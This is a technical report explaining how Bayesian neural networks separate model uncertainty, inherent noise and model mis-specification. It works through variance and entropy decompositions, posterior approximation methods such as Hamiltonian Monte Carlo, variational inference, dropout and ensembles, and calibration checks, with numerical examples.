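# Model uncertainty, inherent noise and model mis-specification in the predictions of Bayesian neural networks

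## How a Bayesian neural network produces a prediction and its spread

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. An ordinary network has one value for each weight and gives one forecast, whereas a Bayesian one makes a forecast for every plausible setting of the weights and averages them to get its prediction. It also gives a spread, which indicates how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction. Someone who monitors electricity demand for signs of a fault needs both the prediction and the spread to judge which readings are unusual.

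Yarin Gal's thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty* (2016) traces the idea of placing a distribution over network weights to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Denker and colleagues proposed it in 1987. A 1989 paper by Tishby, Levin and Solla is the earliest that Gal could find on what researchers would now call a Bayesian neural network. MacKay and Neal studied such networks at length in the 1990s.

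A forecast can miss for several reasons, and three of them matter most here:

- **Model uncertainty** is uncertainty about which weights are right. It normally shrinks as training data accumulate.
- **Inherent noise** is the variation in the outcome that remains when the inputs and the true process are known. More data of the same kind do not reduce it.
- **Model mis-specification** means that no setting of the weights, combined with the form of noise the network assumes, matches the true process.

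The division into model uncertainty, inherent noise and model mis-specification comes from *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017). That paper uses "mis-specification" for test data that come from a different population than the training data, which is a separate problem from the one this report calls mis-specification. Many authors call model uncertainty "epistemic" (relating to knowledge) and inherent noise "aleatoric" (relating to chance).

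### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Here $w$ denotes all the weights together, $x$ an input and $y$ its outcome. The network's builder chooses a prior, $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. The builder also chooses a likelihood, $p(y \mid x, w)$, the distribution of outcomes at input $x$ if the weights are $w$. For a numerical outcome, this is usually a normal distribution centred at the network's output with some noise variance $\sigma^2$. For classification, the softmax function turns the network's scores into class probabilities that add up to one.

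Each setting of the weights therefore gives a complete description of how outcomes depend on inputs, and the set of all these descriptions is the hypothesis space. Both the network and the assumed noise limit this space. If the likelihood has a constant noise variance, no hypothesis in the space has noise that grows with the input, however flexible the network is. The term "model uncertainty" has two meanings in the literature. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use it in the more common sense of doubt about the weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reserve it for doubt about the choice of hypothesis space and call doubt about the weights "approximation uncertainty".

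Training data $D$ turn the prior into the posterior through Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Weight settings gain probability if they made the observed outcomes likely, and otherwise lose it. The denominator is the average of the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of any interest, so in practice the posterior is always an approximation. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the main trade-off. Sampling methods approach the true posterior if they run for long enough, but they need a lot of computation. Methods that fit a simpler distribution instead are faster but biased.

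### Averaging over the posterior

To forecast the outcome $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, the network combines the distributions from all settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The predictive distribution is an integral with no closed form for neural networks. The standard approximation, which *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) still uses, is to draw weight settings from the posterior, compute the outcome distribution under each, and take the plain average of these distributions. A single network with the average weights would in general give a different answer.

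Averaging forecasts loses information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with a coin. If every bias from never heads to always heads is equally probable, the predictive probability of heads is one half. It is also one half if the coin is known to be fair. Yet we would learn a great deal about the coin's bias from a few hundred tosses in the first case, and nothing in the second. Distinguishing such cases requires looking at the separate forecasts that went into the average.

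### Splitting the variance

For numerical outcomes the tool is the law of total variance. Let $m(w)$ be the mean forecast under weights $w$, and $v(w)$ the noise variance under the same weights. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so for any fixed setting of the weights

$$\mathbb{E}[y^{*2} \mid w] = v(w) + m(w)^2.$$

Averaging both sides over the posterior gives $\mathbb{E}[y^{*2}] = \mathbb{E}[v(w)] + \mathbb{E}[m(w)^2]$. The mean of the predictive distribution is $\mathbb{E}[m(w)]$. Subtract its square from both sides, and the two terms in $m$ combine into a variance:

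$$\operatorname{Var}(y^*) = \operatorname{Var}[m(w)] + \mathbb{E}[v(w)].$$

The total variance equals the variance of the mean forecasts plus the average noise variance. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues interpret the first term as model uncertainty, because only the weights contribute to it, and the second as inherent noise, because it would remain even if the weights were known exactly.

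Suppose a posterior has just three weight settings, all equally likely, which forecast 10, 12 and 14 for some input, each with a noise variance of 4. The average forecast is 12. The three forecasts lie 2, 0 and 2 away from it, so their variance is $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67$. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 6.67, or a standard deviation of 2.58. Counting only the noise would give a standard deviation of 2, and a 95% interval of about 12 ± 3.9 instead of about 12 ± 5.1.

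If we then observe the value 13 at the same input, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the setting that predicted 10 from 0.33 to 0.16 and raises the other two to 0.42 each. The variance of the mean forecasts falls from 2.67 to 2.03. The noise variance stays at 4, and more observations would not reduce it.

With a real network the calculation runs on samples. Kendall and Gal let the network output a noise variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$ alongside each forecast $\hat y_t$, so that the noise can differ from input to input, and over $T$ draws of the weights they compute

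$$\operatorname{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat\sigma_t^2 .$$

The first two terms together are the variance of the forecasts, and they cancel only when every draw gives the same forecast. When the noise is too complicated for a single variance output, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use nested sampling. They draw a set of weights, sample the noise many times with those weights fixed, then repeat with another set. They used 200 sets of weights and 200 noise samples for each, which required 40,000 runs of the network per input.

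### Splitting the entropy

Variance is awkward when the outcome is a class, because "cat" and "lorry" have no numerical distance between them. The usual substitute is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y),$$

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

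Entropy splits in much the same way as variance:

$$H\big[p(y^* \mid x^*, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y^* \mid x^*, w)]\big] + I(y^*; w).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, meaning the average of the entropies that the separate weight settings give, and it plays the part of inherent noise. What remains is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is the amount that learning one would tell us, on average, about the other. It plays the part of model uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also write it as the average divergence of each setting's forecast from the averaged forecast,

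$$I(y^*; w) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid w) \ln \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}\Big],$$

which makes two things plain. Splitting the logarithm gives back total entropy minus expected entropy, and the quantity is zero only if all the settings give the same probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely weight settings, which give the positive class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, and the total entropy is 0.693. Each setting has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both settings give 0.5 instead, the average and the total entropy are the same, but the expected entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information for the coin of unknown bias lies between these two values.

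| Forecasts for the positive class | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| every value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used mutual information to choose which examples to pay a human to label. A label is worth paying for in the first row because it would be strong evidence against one of the two settings. In the second row, both settings treat the label as a coin toss, so it would not help to tell them apart.

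The last row of the table uses a uniform distribution over the bias, the standard way to represent complete ignorance, but its mutual information is about half that of the first row. Wimmer and colleagues count this against the measure because they would expect model uncertainty to be greatest when the learner knows least. A milder reading is that mutual information measures how strongly the plausible forecasts disagree, which is related to ignorance but not the same.

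The two splits can also disagree on the same problem. For example, one weight setting might forecast a single bell curve around 12, while another forecasts two narrow humps near 10 and 14, with the same overall mean and variance. Because the means agree, the variance split gives zero model uncertainty. Mutual information is above zero because it depends on the whole shape of each distribution. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) draws this contrast between the two measures. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) bases the choice between variance and entropy on the loss assigned to a bad forecast. Variance follows if the loss is the squared error, and entropy follows if it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

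### The assumption behind both splits

Both identities hold algebraically for any prior and likelihood, including very bad ones, but a claim about real outcomes based on the total can still be wrong.

If the weights that forecast 12 in the three-forecast example are right, the prediction of 12 misses only because of noise, and its expected squared error is 4. If the weights that forecast 10 or 14 are right, the prediction is also off by 2, and the expected squared error is $4 + 4 = 8$. The average of 8, 4 and 8 is 6.67, which is the total variance. So the total variance estimates the squared error by averaging over only the possibilities that the posterior allows. If the true mean at this input is 20, the expected squared error is $8^2 + 4 = 68$, about ten times the reported figure, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that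 a quantity computed from the model alone is not guaranteed to be accurate and can be checked only against outside data.

The total therefore captures the full uncertainty only if the model can express the process that generates the new outcome and that process has not changed since training. If either condition fails, model uncertainty and inherent noise together leave out part of the error, which is why model mis-specification is counted as a third source.

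The first condition fails under model mis-specification, when the true distribution of outcomes given inputs lies outside the hypothesis space. Wimmer and colleagues mention this in a footnote as a further source of uncertainty that is "difficult to tackle formally and often omitted from the analysis". The second condition fails under distribution shift, when the training and test data come from different populations. Zhu and Laptev call this second failure "misspecification". Either failure can occur without the other. A straight line fitted to a curved relation is wrong even if the population stays the same, and a good model of one coin fails when the coin is replaced by one with a different bias.

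Distribution shift takes more than one form. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not, as when a model trained to recognise angry posts on one social network is used on another where people write about different things. In conditional shift, often called concept shift, the relation changes, as when a classifier of "local" news is used for a newspaper in another city. Both examples follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). A single cause can produce both shifts. If a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, doctors see more patients with those symptoms, and a given symptom becomes stronger evidence of the disease.

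Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to distinguish when the test inputs lie where there were no training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, fails there because the training population has no such relation at those inputs.

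## Model uncertainty, or not knowing the right weights

For a numerical outcome, model uncertainty at an input $x$ is the first term of the variance split, the variance of the mean forecast $m(x,w)$ over the posterior:

$$U(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[m(x,w)\big].$$

Model uncertainty is defined for one input at a time, and the same posterior can leave little of it at one input and a lot at another. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) defines the term more broadly, to include uncertainty from an unsuitable network structure and from unfamiliar inputs. This report classes those as mis-specification and distribution shift.

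### Why it shrinks with data

The simplest possible model has a single weight $\mu$, which is its forecast for every input. Let the prior on $\mu$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each observation equal $\mu$ plus normal noise of variance 0.25. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of $n$ observations and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p(\mu \mid D) = -\frac{\mu^2}{2} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(y_i-\mu)^2}{2 \times 0.25} + \text{const} = -\frac{1+4n}{2}\,\mu^2 + 4\mu\sum_{i=1}^n y_i + \text{const}.$$

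This is the logarithm of a normal density with variance $1/(1+4n)$. Each observation adds 4 to the precision, which is one over the variance.

| Observations | Model uncertainty | Inherent noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.25 | 0.309 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

After four observations the noise is about four times as large as the model uncertainty, and after a hundred observations, a hundred times as large. More data after that hardly changes the forecast interval.

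The same thing happens in larger models because data keep lowering the odds of wrong weights. Suppose the weights $w_0$ reproduce the true process and $w_1$ is a rival. Each observation changes the log odds of $w_0$ against $w_1$ by $\ln p(y \mid x, w_0) - \ln p(y \mid x, w_1)$. The average of this change under the true process is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is positive whenever they differ. If the true mean in the example is 0 and the rival mean is 0.5, the average gain is 0.5 nats per observation. Ten observations then typically multiply the odds of $w_0$ by $e^5$, or about 150.

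The argument requires the model to be correctly specified, meaning that a $w_0$ exists. Under that condition and some regularity conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies. As Haußmann and colleagues explain, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution with variance $1/(nI)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply neighbouring weights can be distinguished from one observation. The prior no longer matters in this limit. In the example $I = 4$, so the theorem gives a variance of $1/(4n)$, which at $n = 100$ agrees with the exact answer to two significant figures.

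Neural networks break the regularity conditions. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the weights change but the forecasts stay the same, so the posterior has many equally high peaks and never concentrates on one point. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, mention such symmetries as a reason the standard theorem does not carry over. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states without this qualification the usual expectation that, with infinite data, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. It is safer to expect this uncertainty to vanish in a network's forecasts than in its weights, and only at inputs that the training data cover.

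### Why distant data may not help

If two settings of the weights give the same predictions at every training input, the divergence between those predictions is zero, and no amount of data at those inputs can distinguish the two settings. They may still give different predictions at the input we care about.

Suppose a model predicts $w_1$ for negative inputs and $w_2$ for positive ones, with the same prior and noise as before. A hundred observations at $x=-1$ reduce the variance of $w_1$ to 0.0025 but leave the variance of $w_2$ at 1, so the model uncertainty at $x=1$ does not change. By contrast, if the model is a straight line through the origin, $m = wx$, one observation at $x=10$ adds $4 \times 10^2 = 400$ to the precision of $w$ and reduces the model uncertainty at $x=1$ from 1 to 0.0025.

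A real network lies somewhere between the two, and a linear approximation shows where. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, replace the network near its fitted weights $w^*$ by

$$m(x,w) \approx m(x,w^*) + J(x)\,(w-w^*),$$

where the row vector $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the forecast with respect to each weight. With prior covariance $S_0$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ and the model uncertainty are then

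$$\Sigma^{-1} = S_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} J(x_n)^{\mathsf T} J(x_n), \qquad U(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\mathsf T}.$$

A training example adds precision only along its own direction $J(x_n)$. If the forecast at $x$ depends on quite different weights, $J(x)$ points in another direction and the example doesn't reduce the forecast's uncertainty. For example, if a hidden unit outputs zero on every training input, the data don't constrain its incoming weights. Those weights keep their prior spread, and the unit may switch on at a new input. Distant data reduce the straight line's variance so effectively only because the model assumes that one slope holds everywhere. If that assumption is false, the variance is too small.

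### Sampling the posterior: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Every practical method supplies a stand-in for the exact posterior. Most methods produce a set of weight settings $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and use the variance of their forecasts,

$$\hat U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(m(x,w_t)-\bar m(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar m(x)$ is the average forecast. What matters is where the $w_t$ come from.

In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Radford Neal brought to neural networks in the 1990s, they come from a simulated particle that slides over the posterior as over a landscape. The algorithm gives each weight a momentum and defines the energy

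$$H(w,r) = -\ln p(w \mid D) + \tfrac12 r^{\mathsf T} r,$$

where $r$ is the vector of momenta. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a fresh momentum from a standard normal distribution.
2. Move the particle in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one updates the momentum by half a step using the gradient of $\ln p(w \mid D)$, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step.
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$, which corrects for the error of the finite steps. Otherwise stay at the old point.
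4. Record the weights.

The intractable denominator of Bayes' rule is a constant, so it drops out of both the gradient and the energy difference. If the chain runs long enough, the weights recorded after a discarded initial stretch are draws from the true posterior. These draws are used directly to compute $\hat U(x)$.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires an enormous amount of computation, because every leapfrog step needs a pass through the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on a 20-layer image classifier using 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, so three chains of 290 samples required more than 60 million passes through the data. They presented this as a scientific tool and said it was not meant for practical use.

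Even so, the chains did not explore the whole posterior. The usual check compares the variance across chains with the variance within each one, and a ratio near 1 suggests that they explored the same regions. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities for the images, but it was very large for some individual weights. A single chain is also very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks (modes). It still produced varied predictions, seemingly because the regions it could reach were large and connected.

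Stochastic-gradient versions compute each step from a small random batch of data. This makes them computationally feasible, but *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) warns that it can also make them heavily biased.

### Fitting a simpler distribution: variational inference and Laplace

Variational inference, which Hinton and van Camp applied to networks in 1993, turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a convenient family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The usual choice, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Writing out the divergence with Bayes' rule shows why the search is feasible:

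$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D \mid w)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) + \ln p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect the optimisation. Of the other two, one favours weights that fit the data and the other penalises distance from the prior. At each training step the algorithm draws $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, so that gradients can be computed with respect to the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. After training, it draws weights in the same way to compute $\hat U(x)$. Using a mean and a standard deviation for each weight doubles the number of parameters, and each forecast needs $T$ runs of the network.

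Mean-field fits ignore the correlations between weights, so they can understate model uncertainty at some inputs and overstate it at others. For example, suppose the true posterior of two weights is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent fit gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. At an input where the prediction is $w_1 + w_2$, the true variance due to model uncertainty is 3.8, but the fit gives 0.38, a tenth of the true value. At an input where the prediction is $w_1 - w_2$, the true variance is 0.2 and the fit again gives 0.38, nearly twice the true value.

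David MacKay introduced the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992. It starts from an ordinary trained network. Training with a penalty on large weights finds a peak $w^*$ of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. The method then measures how sharply the log posterior curves downward at the peak, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \big[-\nabla^2 \ln p(w \mid D)\big]^{-1}_{w = w^*}.$$

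The variance estimate is $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^{\mathsf T}$ if the user linearises the network, and $\hat U(x)$ with draws from this normal distribution otherwise.

The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 120 trillion entries for a network of 11 million weights. Practitioners therefore simplify it. The Gauss–Newton approximation replaces second derivatives of the network with products of first derivatives. A diagonal version then discards all correlations between weights, while a Kronecker-factored version keeps approximate correlations within each layer and discards those between layers.

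A Gaussian approximation also fits badly where the true posterior is skewed. Immer and colleagues showed this with a two-weight classifier whose exact posterior they could sample. The Laplace approximation extended into regions where the true posterior had almost no probability, and weights sampled there gave very poor predictions. Predicting with the linearised network instead of the original corrected most of these errors, because the approximate curvature is that of the linearised network.

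Both methods usually describe only one peak, which *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls crude given how many peaks neural networks have. Suppose that two equally probable peaks give predictions of 10 and 14, each with a local variance of 0.1. Each prediction is 2 away from the average, which adds 4 to the variance, so the true model uncertainty is 4.1, but a fit to one peak gives only 0.1.

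### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting: during training, the network switches off a random selection of units for each example. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the switching on when the network makes forecasts. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived it as a form of variational inference. Their approximating distribution for a layer's weight matrix is

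$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where $M$ is the matrix that training learns and $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. They put this $q$ into the variational objective and estimated its first term with one random draw per training example. The result is the ordinary dropout loss. The divergence from the prior becomes, approximately, the usual penalty on large weights. So a network trained with dropout has already gone through an approximate Bayesian fit, on their account to a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a distribution directly on functions.

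Each run with new random switches supplies one $w_t$ for $\hat U(x)$. The total variance adds a constant noise term $\tau^{-1}$, where

$$\tau = \frac{p\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

depends on the number of training examples $N$, the penalty strength $\lambda$ and a prior length-scale $\ell$. The method needs no extra training, and the $T$ runs can go in parallel, which explains much of its popularity.

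In the unknown-mean example, dropout with a fixed $p$ gives a forecast variance that does not shrink as data accumulate. Fitting the single weight by least squares, with dropout at $p = 0.9$ and no penalty, gives $M = 1$ if the observations average 1. The forecast is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, whether there are four observations or a million. Spreading the forecast over many units would reduce the variance, but more data would still not make it vanish. Tuning $p$ as part of the fit could fix this, but users often set it in advance, as Gal and Ghahramani did with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one experiment.

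The networks in that experiment were trained on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings and had to extrapolate far beyond them. An ordinary dropout network gave a senseless value with full confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave senseless values, but with a wide spread around them. With one type of unit, the spread was visible only when plotted at eight standard deviations, so the size of the spread depends heavily on the network's design.

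A deep ensemble is simpler still. The user trains several ordinary networks on the same data from different random starts, usually each to its own MAP estimate, and computes $\hat U(x)$ using each network's weights as one $w_t$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made the method popular in 2017, though ensembles of networks go back to at least 1990. Ten members take ten times as much computation to train and run as one network. Members can land on different peaks of the posterior, including peaks that a single-peak method would miss.

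An ensemble ignores the spread around each peak, gives every peak equal weight, and cannot show how the fit would change with a different training set. In the unknown-mean example, which is the extreme case, the posterior has one peak, so all members find the same $\mu$ and their disagreement is zero, although the true model uncertainty after four observations is 0.059. Ensembles work on neural networks only because different training runs end at different weights. As a compromise, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) recommends fitting a variational approximation from several starts and mixing the results, which covers several peaks and some of the spread around each.

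### Whether dropout and ensembles count as Bayesian

The argument for dropout is that it minimises a KL divergence to a posterior, which is variational inference whatever the shape of $q$. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original one. They found that its predictive posterior gives zero probability to the true model on problems with a known exact answer. They also found that its several peaks, which Gal and Ghahramani had presented as a property of the predictive distribution, come from the random switches and are absent from the true posterior. The one-weight example has both faults. Dropout's distribution has two peaks, at 0 and $M$, and gives zero probability to every value between them, while the exact posterior has one peak.

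*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) later tested Monte Carlo dropout against better references, namely Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, which share the same posterior when layers are very wide. It also cites earlier findings that the method is highly sensitive to the dropout rate. The derivation justifies calling dropout "variational", but it does not show that the best $q$ of this form is close to the posterior.

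Ensembles have a weaker Bayesian derivation but better results. Izmailov and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run. The ensemble's forecasts were about as close to that run as those of a standard stochastic-gradient sampler, and closer than those of standard variational inference. They concluded that ensembles, often treated as the non-Bayesian alternative, approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods called Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who advocate sampling in *Position*, object that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, and that adding members does not generally make it one.

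Both positions can be true, since one concerns what a procedure converges to and the other how close it gets with limited compute. Closeness seems the more useful standard for someone who needs a variance in practice. But it is incomplete, because the accurate posterior itself did worse than ensembles on corrupted images.

### Which methods run on large networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in its full form remains a reference for small problems. Sampling has nevertheless moved up in scale, mostly by starting the chains from networks that ordinary training has already fitted. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling then takes roughly as long as the initial training, where older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They gathered these results from recent studies:

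| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-18) | 11.2 million | Log predictive density, higher is better | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Log predictive density, higher is better | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide image classifier | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood, lower is better | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
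| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text, higher is better | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

The gains are uneven. Accuracy on the vision transformer was the same for both methods, and the language model's loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. Prediction now uses the most computing resources, since running every stored sample can take up to 1,000 times as much as running one plain network, even in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer want research to focus on compressing the samples.

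For language models with billions of weights, researchers commonly treat only a small part of the model as uncertain, such as its low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added alongside the frozen weights of a pretrained model. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applies variational inference to these adapters, while other groups use sampling. The resulting variance excludes any uncertainty about the frozen weights.

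Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much less language models disagree when they share part of their training to save compute. They compared these pairs with independently trained pairs, measuring disagreement by how much pooling the members' forecasts lowers the loss. Pairs that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent pairs. Pairs of adapters trained on a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of full models that branched from the same checkpoint. The methods that use the least compute for large models therefore estimate uncertainty from the models that disagree least.

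In fully independent ensembles of small character-level models that the team trained itself, disagreement barely changed with more training data after an early phase, rather than shrinking like the $1/(1+4n)$ of the unknown-mean example. Ensemble disagreement reflects both uncertainty that more data can remove and the randomness of training. Disagreement also falls with model size, but slowly. Across the model families, a tenfold increase in size left roughly 63% to 83% of it. Even a diverse ensemble's disagreement cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

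### Epistemic calibration

Because many methods only approximate model uncertainty, users need a way to check their estimates against outcomes. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a check for problems with two classes. For each input, a method produces a set of probabilities for the positive class, such as one from each ensemble member. This set forms a distribution $\Psi$ with mean $\Delta$. The method is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same $\Psi$, the share of positive outcomes equals $\Delta$.

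Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the mean alone, so errors can cancel. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 for two groups of equal size, with a narrow spread in one and a wide spread in the other. If the true shares are 0.8 and 0.6, they average 0.7, so the model passes the ordinary test, but it fails Hoarau's.

Let $P$ be the true share of positives for a given $\Psi$, and let $\phi$ be a probability drawn from $\Psi$. The average squared error of a single draw is

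$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-\phi)^2\big] = (P-\Delta)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\phi).$$

The reported variance therefore equals the average squared error exactly when $P = \Delta$. The Expected Epistemic Calibration Error (EECE) estimates the gap between the two. It sorts $n$ test inputs into bins whose members received similar sets of probabilities, and computes

$$\text{EECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_b - c_{kb})^2 - v_b \,\right|,$$

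where $n_b$ is the number of inputs in bin $b$, $a_b$ their share of positives, $c_{kb}$ the average forecast of member $k$, and $v_b$ the average reported variance. If two members forecast 0.6 and 0.8 throughout a bin, the reported variance is 0.01. With 70% positives the squared errors also average 0.01, and the bin adds nothing. With 90% positives they average 0.05, which leaves a gap of 0.04.

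That gap is $(0.9-0.7)^2$, the squared error of the mean. Members that forecast 0.5 and 0.9 have four times the variance but would also pass at 70% positives, as would a single calibrated network with no variance. A low EECE therefore shows that the average forecast is right within each group, but not that the reported variance is the right size.

Hoarau finds that calibration depends on whether the model's assumptions hold. Bayesian logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on data from two overlapping normal distributions, for which a straight boundary is optimal. Hoarau also compressed the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and used them for ten tasks, each separating one class from the rest. On these tasks, Bayesian logistic regression had the second-worst average calibration error among the methods designed for this kind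 of variance, while Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles had errors of 0.01 or less in every task.

The photographs are weaker evidence than that average suggests. The error of logistic regression was 0.24 for trucks and rounded to 0.00 for each of the other nine classes. A straight boundary presumably describes birds and frogs poorly too, so a failure confined to trucks may have another cause. The clouds support the finding more directly, but only where the assumptions are true.

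## Inherent noise, and what makes it irreducible

Inherent noise is the spread of the true conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of outcomes among all cases that share the recorded input $x$. For a numerical outcome the usual measure is the variance,

$$\sigma^2(x) = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x),$$

and for a class it is the entropy of $p(y \mid x)$. Someone who knew this distribution exactly would still face the spread. The definition does not mention weights, so noise depends only on the process and on which inputs people record. The average noise variance $\mathbb{E}[v(w)]$ in the variance split is a network's estimate of the noise, and it can be far from the true value.

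### Constant and input-dependent noise

Noise is homoscedastic if $\sigma^2(x)$ is the same at every input, and heteroscedastic if it varies. In Kendall and Gal's example of estimating distances in photographs, a richly textured scene with strong perspective lines should allow a confident estimate, while a blank wall should not. In classification the noise nearly always depends on the input, because the class probabilities do.

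A network with a variance output can represent constant noise by learning a constant output, as *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) points out. A model that assumes constant noise cannot represent noise that varies with the input. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for half the inputs and 9 for the other half. The constant-noise model fits the average variance, 5, so its 95% intervals extend 4.4 on either side of the mean. They contain practically every outcome at the quiet inputs but only 86% at the noisy ones. Overall coverage is 93%, so checking only that figure would hardly reveal the problem.

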